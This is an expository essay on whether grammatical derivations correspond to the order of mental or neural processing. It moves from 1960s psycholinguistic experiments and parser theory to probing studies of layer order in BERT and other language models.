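An old pair of examples shows why a sentence's derivation might matter. In "John is easy to please", other people please John, while in "John is eager to please", John pleases other people. The transformational grammars of the 1960s derived both sentences from simpler underlying structures and gave them the same final structure apart from the words "easy" and "eager". They represented the difference in meaning only in the derivations, where "John" starts as the object of "please" in the first sentence and as its subject in the second. A speaker could not tell who pleases whom from the final structures alone.

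Later grammars usually leave a silent marker in the final structure at each position a phrase has moved from. These markers record much of the derivation's history, which makes the derivation look superfluous. Hunter argues that linguists introduced the markers for unrelated reasons and that the theory may be able to do without them instead of the derivations. But the markers supply the information that speakers need about "easy" and "eager", so this pair cannot show that speakers represent the operations. To show that, Hunter needs two grammars that differ only in their operations.

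Two grammars can derive the phrase "what John eats" by different steps. One has the operations *merge* and *move*. It merges "eats" with "what", merges in "John", merges in a silent element that introduces the clause, and then moves "what" to the front. The other has the operations *insert* and *build*. *Insert* places an item in a holding area without attaching it, and *build* takes an item from the holding area and attaches it, whether for the first time or again. "What" goes into the holding area, becomes the object of "eats", stays on hold because it still has to reach the front, and attaches there at the end. The first derivation takes four steps and the second takes seven, but the final structures are identical.

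Hunter adds probabilities to the grammars to get predictions from them. Each kind of operation has an adjustable weight, and he chooses the weights that make a sample of sentences as probable as possible. His invented language has six sentences. The sample contains 21 instances of five of them, including ten of "boys will shave" and one of "who will shave themselves". Merge and move have separate weights, whereas build has one weight for both first and later attachments, so the same sample affects the two grammars differently.

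The link to behaviour is *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word | preceding words).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one quarter has a surprisal of 2. Many psycholinguists think higher surprisal predicts greater difficulty in reading or listening.

| | Merge and move | Insert and build |
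|---|---|---|
| Probability of "who will shave" | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| Probability of "who will shave themselves" | 0.042 | 0.095 |
| Surprisal of "who" | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Surprisal of "themselves" | 2.2 | 1.0 |

These are the only two sentences that begin with "who", and their probabilities add up to 0.19 in both grammars, so "who" is equally surprising in both. (Hunter gives its surprisal as 2.3 in the insert-and-build grammar because he rounds 0.095 to 0.10 before adding.) After "who will shave", the probability of "themselves" is 0.042 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.22, in the merge-and-move grammar and 0.095 ÷ 0.19, or 0.5, in the insert-and-build grammar. A person with the merge-and-move grammar should therefore find the last word nearly as hard as the first, while a person with the insert-and-build grammar should find it much easier.

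Hunter gives a similar example for learning, in which two learners would draw opposite conclusions from the same 26 sentences. They have to decide whether the unknown word "foo" in "foo boys will shave" is a determiner like "some" or a question word like "why". For the learner with merge and move, the determiner analysis fits the data 64,900 times better. For the learner with insert and build, the question-word analysis fits about a third better.

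Hunter offers these as demonstrations with artificial data, not findings about people. They also depend on his decision to give each operation its own weight. He acknowledges that someone who considers the two grammars notational variants could describe the results as two ways of assigning weights within one grammar. The argument still refutes the claim that derivations with the same end product can never differ in their predictions.

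Hunter's surprisal prediction does not support any particular order of mental steps. Surprisal depends on the probabilities of complete sentences, which Hunter calculates from the operations in each derivation tree. The surprisal of each word would be the same whether a listener recovered the tree top-down, bottom-up or left-corner. An experiment that confirmed the lower value for "themselves" would favour build over merge and move under Hunter's assumptions, but it would not show when the listener carried out any of these operations.

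### Grammars without derivations

Some linguists avoid the problem by writing grammars without derivations. The rule that S consists of an NP and a VP can be read as an instruction to put an NP and a VP together, or as a condition on finished trees, which a node labelled S meets if it has an NP and a VP directly below it. Like Karttunen's conditions for "writer" and "rider", such conditions don't need to be applied in any particular order.

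Ivan Sag and Thomas Wasow defend grammars of this kind because people use the same knowledge for speaking and listening and can take in information in whatever order it becomes available. In subject-verb agreement, for example, a listener who hears "the dogs" can expect a plural verb. If a cough hides the end of "dogs", the listener can infer the plural from "bark". A condition that subject and verb must match in number covers both cases, whereas a rule that copies the number from the subject to the verb suggests a direction that the listener does not always follow. Ray Jackendoff makes a related argument for constraints that listeners can use to get from sound to meaning and speakers can use to get from meaning to sound.

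Phillips and Lewis reply that neutrality about order is a virtue only if people can build the same structure in different orders. If people always use one order, they argue, that counts against grammars without derivations, just as it counts against derivations that run the wrong way. The second fault seems more serious, because a derivation that runs the wrong way is false if read literally, while a grammar that only states a set of conditions is incomplete and can be combined with whichever parser turns out to be right.

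Hunter thinks the two kinds of grammar differ less than they appear to. A linguist who treats a derivation tree as a static object can state conditions on it just as easily as on a sentence structure. He says that for a simple grammar like the one for "dogs bark", the version with operations and the version with conditions are barely distinguishable as hypotheses about the mind.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

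Philosophers have debated the same problem as a question about what it means to follow a rule. In 1970, W. V. Quine distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. Behaviour fits a rule if it conforms to it, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity. A rule guides a person's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Two grammars that generate the same sentences both fit a speaker's behaviour, and most speakers can state neither. Quine was suspicious of the idea that one of the two might still be the speaker's real grammar, and he asked what evidence could decide between them.

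Gareth Evans responded in 1981 by describing a miniature language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences such as "Anna sings" and "Ben sleeps". One theory of the language gives the meaning of each sentence separately and needs a hundred statements. Another needs 21 statements, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences.

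Evans argued that the theories nevertheless describe different speakers. A speaker who fits the shorter theory has a single lasting state for "Anna" that plays a part in understanding all ten sentences containing the name. A speaker who fits the list has a separate ability for each of the hundred sentences. Someone who has learned "Anna sings", "Anna sleeps" and "Ben sings" should therefore understand "Ben sleeps" without further teaching if the shorter theory is right, but would have to learn it separately if the list is right. If an injury takes away the name "Anna", a speaker who fits the shorter theory should lose all ten sentences together, whereas a speaker who fits the list could lose any one sentence alone.

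Martin Davies turned this into a general requirement in the 1980s. If a theory derives the meanings of several sentences from a shared statement, the speaker must have a shared state that helps explain how they understand all of those sentences. He applied the requirement to a much closer pair of theories, one with the 21 statements and another with 20, where the second theory includes how to combine each predicate with a name in the statement for that predicate. If a single state handles all combination, damage to it could destroy the speaker's understanding of every sentence while leaving their understanding of every word intact. No single fault could do this if each predicate has its own means of combining. So a difference of one statement between theories could have observable consequences.

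This is an answer to Quine's demand for evidence, and it also supports the reasoning about the wrong capital of Texas, where the same mistake for several cities pointed to a shared part. But it identifies the parts of a system and what they contribute, which may not determine the order in which they are used. A speaker might retrieve the meaning of "Anna" before that of "sings", after it, or at the same time. In every case, losing "Anna" would affect the same ten sentences, and a new name would become usable with all ten predicates. The only order that follows is that a speaker must have both meanings before combining them, because the combination depends on both.

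## Experiments on whether people process sentences in derivational order

In the 1960s, psychologists tested whether people carry out the steps of a derivation when they process a sentence. They measured how long different sentences take to process. If each step takes some time and people perform the steps one after another, sentences with longer derivations should take longer. This idea is called the *derivational theory of complexity*. Chomsky helped to start it, two years before he wrote that a derivation gives no information about how a speaker proceeds. He and the psychologist George Miller suggested that a grammar with transformations would be more plausible as psychology if researchers could show that people's performance depended on the number and complexity of the transformations in a sentence.

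A transformation is a rule that turns one sentence structure into another. In Chomsky's 1957 grammar, "The secretary has typed the paper" is a kernel sentence, and optional transformations can turn it into a passive ("The paper has been typed by the secretary"), a negative or a question. "Hasn't the paper been typed by the secretary?" needs all three. In his 1965 version, transformations turn a deep structure, which determines the sentence's meaning, into a surface structure, which determines its pronunciation.

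The experiments could show at most that people carry out some mental step for each transformation. They could not show the order of the steps because they measured only total times, and a step of 0.4 seconds and a step of 0.7 seconds take 1.1 seconds in either order. A listener also starts from the surface structure, and so would have to undo the transformations in the reverse of their order in the derivation.

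### Timing the transformations

Miller and McKean (1964) showed people a sentence and asked them to change it mentally in a specified way, for example from active to passive, then call up a list and look for the result. Miller and McKean recorded only the time before the list appeared, and subtracted the time people needed when they had nothing to change. Phillips (1996), in *Order and Structure*, reproduces their averages. Making an active sentence negative took 0.39 seconds, making it passive took 0.74, and doing both took 1.14, almost exactly the sum. Turning a negative into a passive, which means removing one transformation and adding the other, took 1.80 seconds, much longer than simple addition predicts.

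The psychologists Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett objected in 1974 that Miller and McKean had counted the steps wrongly. The negative of "John saw Mary" is "John didn't see Mary", so a further transformation has to add "did". When Phillips included this transformation in the count, the typical prediction error fell from 0.22 to 0.17 seconds. But he had to assume that adding "did" takes time only when neither sentence is a kernel, and he concedes that this assumption makes a sizeable difference, so some of the improvement comes from fitting the model to the data.

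A greater weakness is the task itself, because people who transform sentences on request may not do so when they simply read or listen. McMahon (1963) avoided this problem by asking people to judge quickly whether statements such as "Seven precedes thirteen", "Thirteen is preceded by seven" and "Seven is not preceded by thirteen" were true. Response times again rose with the number of transformations, and Phillips says that nobody seriously challenged the result. However, passive and negative sentences are also longer, which could explain the slower responses. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, also notes that people typically take longer to judge true negative sentences than false ones, although both have the same derivation.

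Savin and Perchonock (1965) measured memory instead of time. They gave people a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, and asked them to repeat the sentence and then as many of the words as they could. People remembered fewer words after sentences with more transformations, which suggested that each transformation takes up space in short-term memory. Glucksberg and Danks (1969) repeated the experiment and found that people took longer to recall the more complex sentences and forgot the words while they did so. The length of this delay predicted their memory for the words better than the number of transformations did. The results therefore didn't show that the transformations themselves took up memory.

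Slobin (1966) produced the result that did the theory the most damage. He read a sentence aloud, showed a picture and timed how long people took to decide whether the sentence was true of it. Some of his passives were reversible, such as "The cat is being chased by the dog", where the cat could equally well have chased the dog. Others were not, such as "The flowers are being watered by the girl". Phillips gives these times, in seconds:

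| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Reversible, negative | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| Non-reversible | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Non-reversible, negative | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Reversible and nonreversible passives have the same derivation, so both should have taken longer than the corresponding active sentences, but only the reversible ones did. Readers of Slobin's study concluded that people can work out who waters what from the meanings of the words, without undoing a transformation.

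Phillips points out that Slobin started timing only after people had heard the whole sentence, when they had probably done most of the work of understanding it. The false versions of the non-reversible sentences were also absurd ("The girl is being watered by the flowers"), so people could reject them before seeing the picture. Forster and Olbrei (1973) presented the words of each sentence in rapid succession and asked people whether the sentence was intelligible and grammatical. Passives took longer than actives, and when Forster and Olbrei controlled for plausibility, it made no difference whether a passive was reversible. Their method measures comprehension more directly than Slobin's, so his result is weak evidence that people skip the passive step.

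### Sentences with more steps that are easier

Fodor, Bever and Garrett, working together and with others, also found pairs of sentences in which the one with the longer derivation seemed to be easier:

| Easier sentence | Harder sentence | Extra step in the easier sentence, on 1960s analyses |
|---|---|---|
| The red house is on fire | The house which is red is on fire | Reduces "which is red" to an adjective |
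| Fido was kissed | Fido was kissed by Tom | Deletes the person who did the kissing |
| John swims faster than Bob | John swims faster than Bob swims | Deletes the second "swims" |
| It is obvious that dogs are man's best friend | The same sentence with the long clause first and no "it" | Moves the long clause to the end |

Fodor, Bever and Garrett concluded in 1974 that people recover the deep and surface structures of sentences but don't use transformations to get from one to the other. In their account, people instead rely on heuristic strategies, which are quick rules of thumb.

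Linguists have since abandoned or reversed most of these analyses. Few now derive "the red house" from "the house which is red", for example, and most transformational accounts of "Fido was kissed" since the early 1970s have not included a deleted phrase. Phillips therefore does not count the pairs as evidence against the theory. Linguists mostly changed their analyses for grammatical reasons, not to fit the response times, so this defence is not circular. But the changes do show how little the experiments could settle at the time. Fortis describes psychologists struggling to keep up with a grammar that changed so fast that a result could count against one version and for the next.

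One kind of counterexample remains despite the changes. "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed" is nearly incomprehensible. "The first shot fired by the tired soldier bitten by the mosquito missed" is much easier, although it contains two passives. Phillips replies that nested clauses are hard for a separate reason, and that the passives help by removing the nesting. He distinguishes the claim that each step adds some difficulty from the claim that a sentence with more steps is always harder. The example refutes only the second claim. But the first is difficult to test unless researchers can measure the other sources of difficulty independently. Otherwise, they could blame any failed prediction on one of those sources.

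### Two assumptions about the parser

Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, accept Slobin's result for the sake of argument and ask whether it would count against transformations. They find that the prediction depends on two assumptions besides the grammar. The first is that the parser works serially, performing one operation at a time. The second, which they call *type transparency*, is that the parser uses the grammar in nearly the form in which linguists write it, so that four transformations in the derivation mean four operations in the parser.

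To show what happens without the first assumption, they adapt a parser designed by the computer scientist Mitchell Marcus. It reads from left to right but can usually look at three items at once. Their version builds the deep and surface structures side by side. An active sentence such as "The girl kissed the boy" takes about six steps, and each phrase goes into the same place in both structures.

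"The eggplant was kissed" takes no longer to process than a comparable active sentence. Berwick and Weinberg's parser makes "the eggplant" the subject in the surface structure. The parser already has access to the verb, and "kiss" needs a living subject, so it holds back a copy of the phrase instead of making it the subject in the deep structure. The form "was kissed" then identifies the sentence as passive. A serial parser would need three operations to attach the verb, find the displaced phrase and attach that phrase as the object. Berwick and Weinberg let their parser do all three in one step.

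In "The boy was kissed", the parser has no early sign that the sentence is passive, because boys can kiss. It makes "the boy" the subject in both structures. When it reaches "was kissed", it has to retrieve the phrase from the deep structure before it can move it, which takes an extra step. The parser therefore needs extra time for reversible passives but not for other passives, as Slobin's participants did, even though it undoes the passive transformation every time.

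The reason is the same as in the circuit that adds four numbers with three additions in two rounds. The time taken depends on the number of rounds, whereas a derivation lists every addition. Doing more at once requires more equipment, but Berwick and Weinberg note that the brain's visual areas already do far more in parallel than their parser needs.

The linguist Joan Bresnan had responded to the same experiments by changing the grammar. In her 1978 theory, speakers store a passive entry for each verb alongside the active one, so they look up "was kissed" instead of undoing a transformation. Looking up either entry takes the same time. Her proposal reduces computation by using more memory. Berwick and Weinberg, whose proposal instead saves time by doing more at once, concluded that the available experiments could not distinguish the two.

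The second assumption can also fail. "John was given a book" seems to need two operations in sequence, one for the passive and one for the pattern "give John a book". Berwick and Weinberg suggest that people might learn these as separate rules and then combine them into a single parsing operation, much as Kaplan and Kay combine a sequence of pronunciation rules into one transducer. The parser would then contain a rule that the grammar lacks, and inspecting its operations would not reveal the steps of the derivation, even though it was built from the separate rules.

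### What remains testable

Berwick and Weinberg explain in a footnote how they would adapt their parser if Forster and Olbrei are right that all passives take longer. They would prevent the parser from using facts such as "eggplants don't kiss" early on, so it would make the same mistake with every passive and need the extra step to correct it. Because the same grammar can accommodate either Slobin's result or its opposite, response times to passives neither support nor refute it.

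A grammar combined with a fully specified parser is still testable. Berwick and Weinberg say that choosing between grammars in this way also requires stating how much computation each operation takes, and having independent reasons to believe in a parser that works that way. They acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify. Their own parser also predicts a difference between passives and questions. It can process the passive in a single step because the displaced phrase is always close to the verb. In a question such as "What did John say that Mary bought?", the distance between "what" and "bought" has no fixed limit, so processing time should increase with distance. If it didn't, the parser would be wrong. But Bresnan's theory makes the same distinction between passives and questions, so even a successful prediction would not favour transformations over stored passives.

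The psycholinguist Janet Dean Fodor ranked arguments of this sort by strength in her 1985 review of a later book by Berwick and Weinberg on why grammars restrict movement. Trotzke, Bader and Frazier (2013) summarise her ranking in *Third Factors and the Performance Interface in Language Design*. The weakest claim is that a parser can obey some constraint of the grammar. A stronger one is that it works better if it does, and the strongest is that it must, given properties for which there is independent evidence. The parallel parser establishes only the weakest kind of claim. It shows that people could use transformations and still produce Slobin's times, which rebuts the argument that they can't but gives no reason to think that they do.

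In 1972, according to Fortis, the psychologist Judith Greene warned that linguists might count every result that suited them as evidence for their grammar and attribute the rest to memory, habit or other aspects of performance.

Researchers still disagree about what the early experiments established. In the usual account, the derivational theory did well at first and later results refuted it. Phillips argues that psychologists lost interest before anyone had refuted it, and that few tried to repair the flawed experiments. Phillips and Lewis (2013) are more cautious. They call the story of the theory's defeat "somewhat stylized history" but decline to claim that the evidence confirmed the theory. Bruening (2018), in *Brief response to Müller*, says that the literature "actually concluded very little". He was answering the linguist Stefan Müller, who had cited Fodor, Bever and Garrett's book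 to argue against grammars that build sentences from the bottom up.

Bruening's verdict seems right. People took longer with passives and negatives in several tasks, which would be surprising if sentence structure made no difference. But length, plausibility and the difficulty of judging negative statements all contributed to the delays, and no experiment separated these factors from the number of transformations well enough to show that people carry out transformations.

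### Building sentences from left to right

Phillips responded differently to the mismatch between derivations and processing, arguing that linguists' derivations should follow the order in which people speak and listen. His evidence comes mainly from *constituency tests*, which linguists use to find out which words in a sentence form a unit.

The tests often conflict. In "Gromit washed the dishes", one test suggests that "washed the dishes" is a unit, because a speaker can move the corresponding words together: "He said he would wash the dishes, and wash the dishes he did." Another suggests that "Gromit washed" is a unit, because a speaker can join it to a similar string: "Gromit washed, and Wallace dried, the dishes." An ordinary tree cannot contain both units, since they overlap at "washed" and neither contains the other.

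Phillips proposes that the two units exist at different times. If the grammar works from left to right, it first joins "Gromit" and "washed". It then attaches "the dishes" to "washed", which creates the unit "washed the dishes" and breaks up "Gromit washed". Tests that apply at different moments therefore find different units. A derivation that starts with "washed the dishes" and adds "Gromit" last never contains the unit "Gromit washed".

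This is a more direct argument about order than the timing experiments provide, because the order of the steps determines which temporary units exist. But it relies on judgments about which sentences are acceptable, and it is hard to infer steps from outputs. Other grammars can account for the conflicts without appealing to time. For example, the linguist David Pesetsky proposed in 1995 that a sentence has two structures at once, and different tests could then be sensitive to different structures. Phillips's account has to explain the full pattern of results better than such rivals do. Even if it succeeds, it concerns the order of a derivation, and a further argument has to connect that order to events in a listener's mind.

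In 1996 Phillips claimed that "the parser is the grammar" and that people understand a sentence by generating it for themselves. He and Lewis later called the slogan misleading, because understanding a sentence also involves choosing which structure to build from the sounds people hear. They hypothesized instead that speaking and listening share a single procedure. This procedure builds a sentence only roughly left to right, because people sometimes create a position for a word before they hear it. In Japanese, for example, the verb comes last, so a listener may need to create a position for it while still hearing the phrases that depend on it.

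There is strong evidence that people build grammatical structure as they hear or read a sentence. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity show a response to almost any grammatical error within a few hundred milliseconds of the word that causes it, so listeners must have built enough structure by that word to recognise the error. People also seem to apply detailed constraints before a sentence is complete. Japanese readers, for instance, apply restrictions on what a pronoun can refer to before they have seen any verb. Some studies suggest that when people misread an ambiguous sentence, they return to where they went wrong and reprocess the words in their original order.

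These results show that people build sentence structure as the words arrive, but they do not show the order of the operations between one word and the next. Many operations could occur in several hundred milliseconds, in series or in parallel, and a top-down parser and a left-corner parser could both detect the error in that time.

Other findings suggest that people don't always build the structure the grammar requires. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", people agree that the baby played, but many also say that Anna dressed the baby. The sentence doesn't mean this, since "the baby" can't be both the object of "dressed" and the subject of "played". The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira concludes that people often settle for a structure that is good enough. Phillips and Lewis reply in general terms that people may build a grammatical structure that doesn't match the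 sentence. For this sentence, that reply works only if people have replaced their first interpretation but still remember it. A single structure that combined both interpretations would be ungrammatical.

Critics also question whether the grammar has to build sentences in the same order as the parser. Bruening sees no contradiction between a grammar that builds upward and a parser that goes from left to right, although he has argued elsewhere that syntax does build from left to right. A person who hears "his declaring them to be wrong" has to begin a verb phrase at "declaring", before hearing the rest of it, and every theory must allow for this whatever order its derivations follow. Trotzke and colleagues go further and argue that separate systems of performance are needed to explain why people accept some sentences that the grammar excludes. Phillips had already addressed examples like "Who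 do you think that left the room?", which most English speakers understand easily but reject. He thinks people can understand such a sentence without successfully parsing it.

Phillips and Lewis admit that a separate but very accurate parser could produce all the evidence they cite for a single system. They prefer one system because a second would explain nothing more. That preference is reasonable, but it is based on simplicity, not on observing the order in which people build sentences.

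### Comparing parser orders in the brain

Brain recordings can improve on total times by following a sentence word by word. The parsers for "dogs bark" all build three nodes (labelled points in the tree), namely S, NP and VP, but they distribute the work differently:

| Parser | Nodes built at "dogs" | Nodes built at "bark" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 2 (S, NP) | 1 (VP) |
| Bottom-up | 1 (NP) | 2 (VP, S) |
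| Left-corner | 2 (NP, S) | 1 (VP) |

A researcher can calculate such counts for every word of a longer text and see which parser's counts best track changes in brain activity. Two words are too few to distinguish top-down from left-corner parsing, but a longer sentence can be enough.

*Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening* applies this method to natural speech. In "Mary eats apples daily", a top-down parser already counts a node for "daily" at the word "eats". A bottom-up parser counts a node only once all its parts have arrived, so it completes the sentence at "daily". The early count makes sense for a speaker, who presumably knows what is coming, but a listener at "eats" has no evidence that "daily" will follow. As the title indicates, brain activity during structure building differed between speaking and listening. This counts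 somewhat against the hypothesis that both use one procedure in one order, but does not refute it, because the same system could build structure further ahead of the words when it already has the message.

The method assumes that brain activity is greater at words where the parser builds more nodes. This is the derivational theory's assumption applied to single words, with brain activity in place of time. Measuring activity is probably better, because if the brain performs several operations at once, the extra work may not take extra time, as Berwick and Weinberg argued, but it might still increase activity. But nobody knows whether each node adds the same amount of activity, or whether the activity occurs when the brain builds the node or when it stores or checks it.

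Researchers also have to decide at which word to count each node. *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain* discusses this problem for the silent markers that moved phrases leave behind. The study assigned the markers' nodes to the following word, when a listener could be certain that the marker was there. That suits a bottom-up parser, which builds structure only after the evidence arrives. Top-down and left-corner parsers predict structure, so for them the nodes arguably belong to the word before. The study therefore recommends repeating the analysis with the nodes moved one word earlier. Without that check, a predictive parser might fit poorly because of where the researchers placed the silent nodes, and the brain could still be building structure in that parser's order.

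## Inferring order from what can be read at each layer

Researchers can save every vector that each layer of a language model produces, but the numbers in a vector aren't labeled with what they represent. To find out, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from a vector, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is *decodable* at that layer. Researchers have often gone further and inferred that information that becomes decodable earlier is computed earlier.

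### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs sentences through the model in which every word has been hand-labeled with its part of speech, and saves each word's vector at layer 1. She then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and classifies the word as a noun if the sum is above a threshold. Its accuracy on new sentences measures how readable parts of speech are at layer 1. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve. If the curve for parts of speech rises at layer 2 and the curve for some other property rises at layer 8, parts of speech become readable earlier, but the model may not have computed them first.

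A probe can score well just by memorising facts about individual words, such as that "dog" is usually a noun. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers introduced control tasks to detect this. In a control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the probe on those labels. The probe can learn the labels only by memorising words, so a high score on the control task casts doubt on a high score on the real one.

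A probe may also be too powerful to be informative. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. A probe with access to all 4,096 numbers in a vector could distinguish two kinds of task at every layer, so its accuracy did not show where anything happened. Yet changing the vectors along one particular direction affected the model's behaviour most at layer 5.

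### The BERT pipeline

Traditional language software is a pipeline of programs. One program labels parts of speech, and the next uses those labels to work out the grammatical structure. Later programs identify names, assign semantic roles (who did what to whom) and resolve coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, has no separate programs for these tasks. It learned mainly by filling in missing words, and it takes in a whole sentence at once rather than left to right.

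In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the order of the traditional NLP pipeline. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks on 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT and summarised the results with two measures.

For one measure, they gave each probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training choose the weights. If *s*(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ, and the weights add up to 1, then

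centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × *s*(ℓ), summed from layer 0 to the last layer *L*.

A high value means the probe relies mostly on later layers. Layer 0 contains each word's vector before BERT combines it with any context.

For the other measure, they trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, the next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement it brings:

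Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1.

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) ÷ Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums running from layer 1 to *L*.

In a four-layer model, for instance, the scores might be 60 at layer 0 and 80, 90, 90 and 95 at layers 1 to 4. The gains are 20, 10, 0 and 5, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 0 + 4 × 5) ÷ 35, or about 1.7.

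On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in both versions of BERT, but the two measures gave different locations in the network. In the 24-layer version, the gains were typically largest in layers 1 to 7, whereas the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early gains come from easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. For some of the semantic tasks, the weights were spread almost evenly over the network. An average can then be misleading, since a task with equal gains at layers 2 and 22 has an expected layer of 12, even though the probe did not improve there.

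Individual sentences often departed from the average order. One began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat". Probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once the probes identified it as the thing that was smoked, they relabelled it as an organisation, here a sports team. In another, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes at first labelled "today" as a date and only later treated "china today" as the name of a television network. A traditional pipeline would not revise an earlier label in this way. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use information about the whole sentence to correct decisions about single words. That is plausible, but the examples show only that one label changed after another became readable. They acknowledge that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

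### Disputes over the BERT result

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis with a Dutch model and a multilingual one and found roughly the same order. They then looked more closely at parts of speech, training a separate probe on each layer of each model, 26 in all. All 26 were right about 85 per cent of the test words, which left 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong.

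The probes could label one of those words correctly at one layer and wrongly at a later one. In one sentence, they mistook the conjunction "maar" ("but") for an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 of the Dutch model and at layers 3 to 7 of the multilingual one, but labelled it correctly before and after. Verbs kept getting easier to identify for more layers than nouns did, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. Part-of-speech labelling therefore has no single place in the sequence of layers. The expected-layer measure does not show these losses, because each probe in the series can also read all earlier layers.

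Names were also hard to place. Tenney and colleagues' summary puts them after grammatical structure, whereas de Vries and colleagues, describing the same study, put them before it. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed that either order can result, depending on the test sentences. They looked at context length, the number of words a prediction has to span, which is short for a grammatical link between neighbouring words and long for one between the first and last words of a long sentence. For several tasks, longer contexts led to a higher expected layer.

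Suppose grammatical links have an expected layer of 2 when short and 5 when long, and names have an expected layer of 3 when short and 6 when long. Links come first when both are the same length. But if the test set contains only long links and short names, names appear to come first, at layer 3 rather than 5. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT. Links had a lower expected layer than names in every range of context length, but names had the lower one when they compared links spanning at least nine words with names spanning three to five.

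They also compared pairs of tasks using the same mix of context lengths for both. The gap between two tasks grew more than fiftyfold in one case and shrank by 86 per cent in another, and some pairs switched order. By varying the mix for each task separately, they could produce 196 rankings of seven tasks. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so BERT's layers still rule out most orders. But a ranking from one test set does not show that BERT does one kind of task before another, since the difference may come from the distance between words.

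In 2022 Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the earlier probing studies and found no conclusive evidence that BERT's layers divide into surface, syntactic and semantic ones. They argued that an explanation of BERT must also account for a word's position in the sentence and differences between training runs, and that layer depth alone may explain BERT poorly.

Studies using other methods have still found the average pattern. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT’s Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge*, reproduced it without training a probe by using the words that BERT predicts at each layer, though the layers differed between categories of word. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax before semantics as the emerging consensus for large language models, and partially confirms it. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026)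 examined the geometry of the vectors in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama and found that early layers separate function words such as "the" from words with more content. The paper links this to the pipeline, but separating the two kinds of word is a much simpler task than working out a sentence's structure.

### Building one sentence across layers

The BERT studies compare different tasks, but *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected layer to study derivation, the order in which the parts of a single structure come together. Its probe is trained to transform the vectors so that the distance between two words matches the number of grammatical links between them. Connecting nearby words then yields a tree.

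In "The concert caused a major stir", local links join "the" to "concert" and "a" and "major" to "stir". The overall structure joins "concert" and "stir" to the verb. A bottom-up model should build the local links first, and a top-down model should start with the overall structure. If both become readable at about the same layers, the model may be building them in parallel.

Someya and colleagues tested English sentences with a single clause and found that local links became readable at earlier layers than the overall structure in BERT, which suggests a bottom-up order. In GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, both became readable at about the same layers, so the BERT result may not generalise to models that generate text. Context length may also explain the BERT result, because links to the verb often span more words than links within a phrase.

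The paper calls this layer-by-layer construction "atemporal" to distinguish it from building a sentence as the words arrive. The layers run one after another, so this is still a claim about order across layers. The method cannot follow order across tokens, which matters for GPT-2 because the vector for "concert" contains nothing about the words after it.

Someya and colleagues also tested whether the timing affects grammatical agreement, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". They found the smaller BERT tended to fail when the overall structure appeared too early, and the larger one when it appeared too late. They suggest the best time is in between. But the two models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 cases, which is too few to be strong evidence of opposite patterns.

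### Questions with several steps

A multi-step question requires several facts, each of which starts from the result of the last. An example with four steps is "Which bay does the river flow into that runs through the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The steps lead from Dallas to Texas, Austin, the Colorado River and finally Matagorda Bay. Dallas is the subject, Matagorda Bay is the answer, and the three items between them are the bridge entities. In symbols, if *e*₀ is the subject and *r*ᵢ is the relation used at each step, then

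*e*ᵢ₊₁ = *r*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ).

If a model follows this sequence through its layers, Texas should appear before Austin, and Austin before the river. Several earlier studies found such an order, but mostly with two-step questions or artificial data. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested two fairly small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, on questions with up to four steps.

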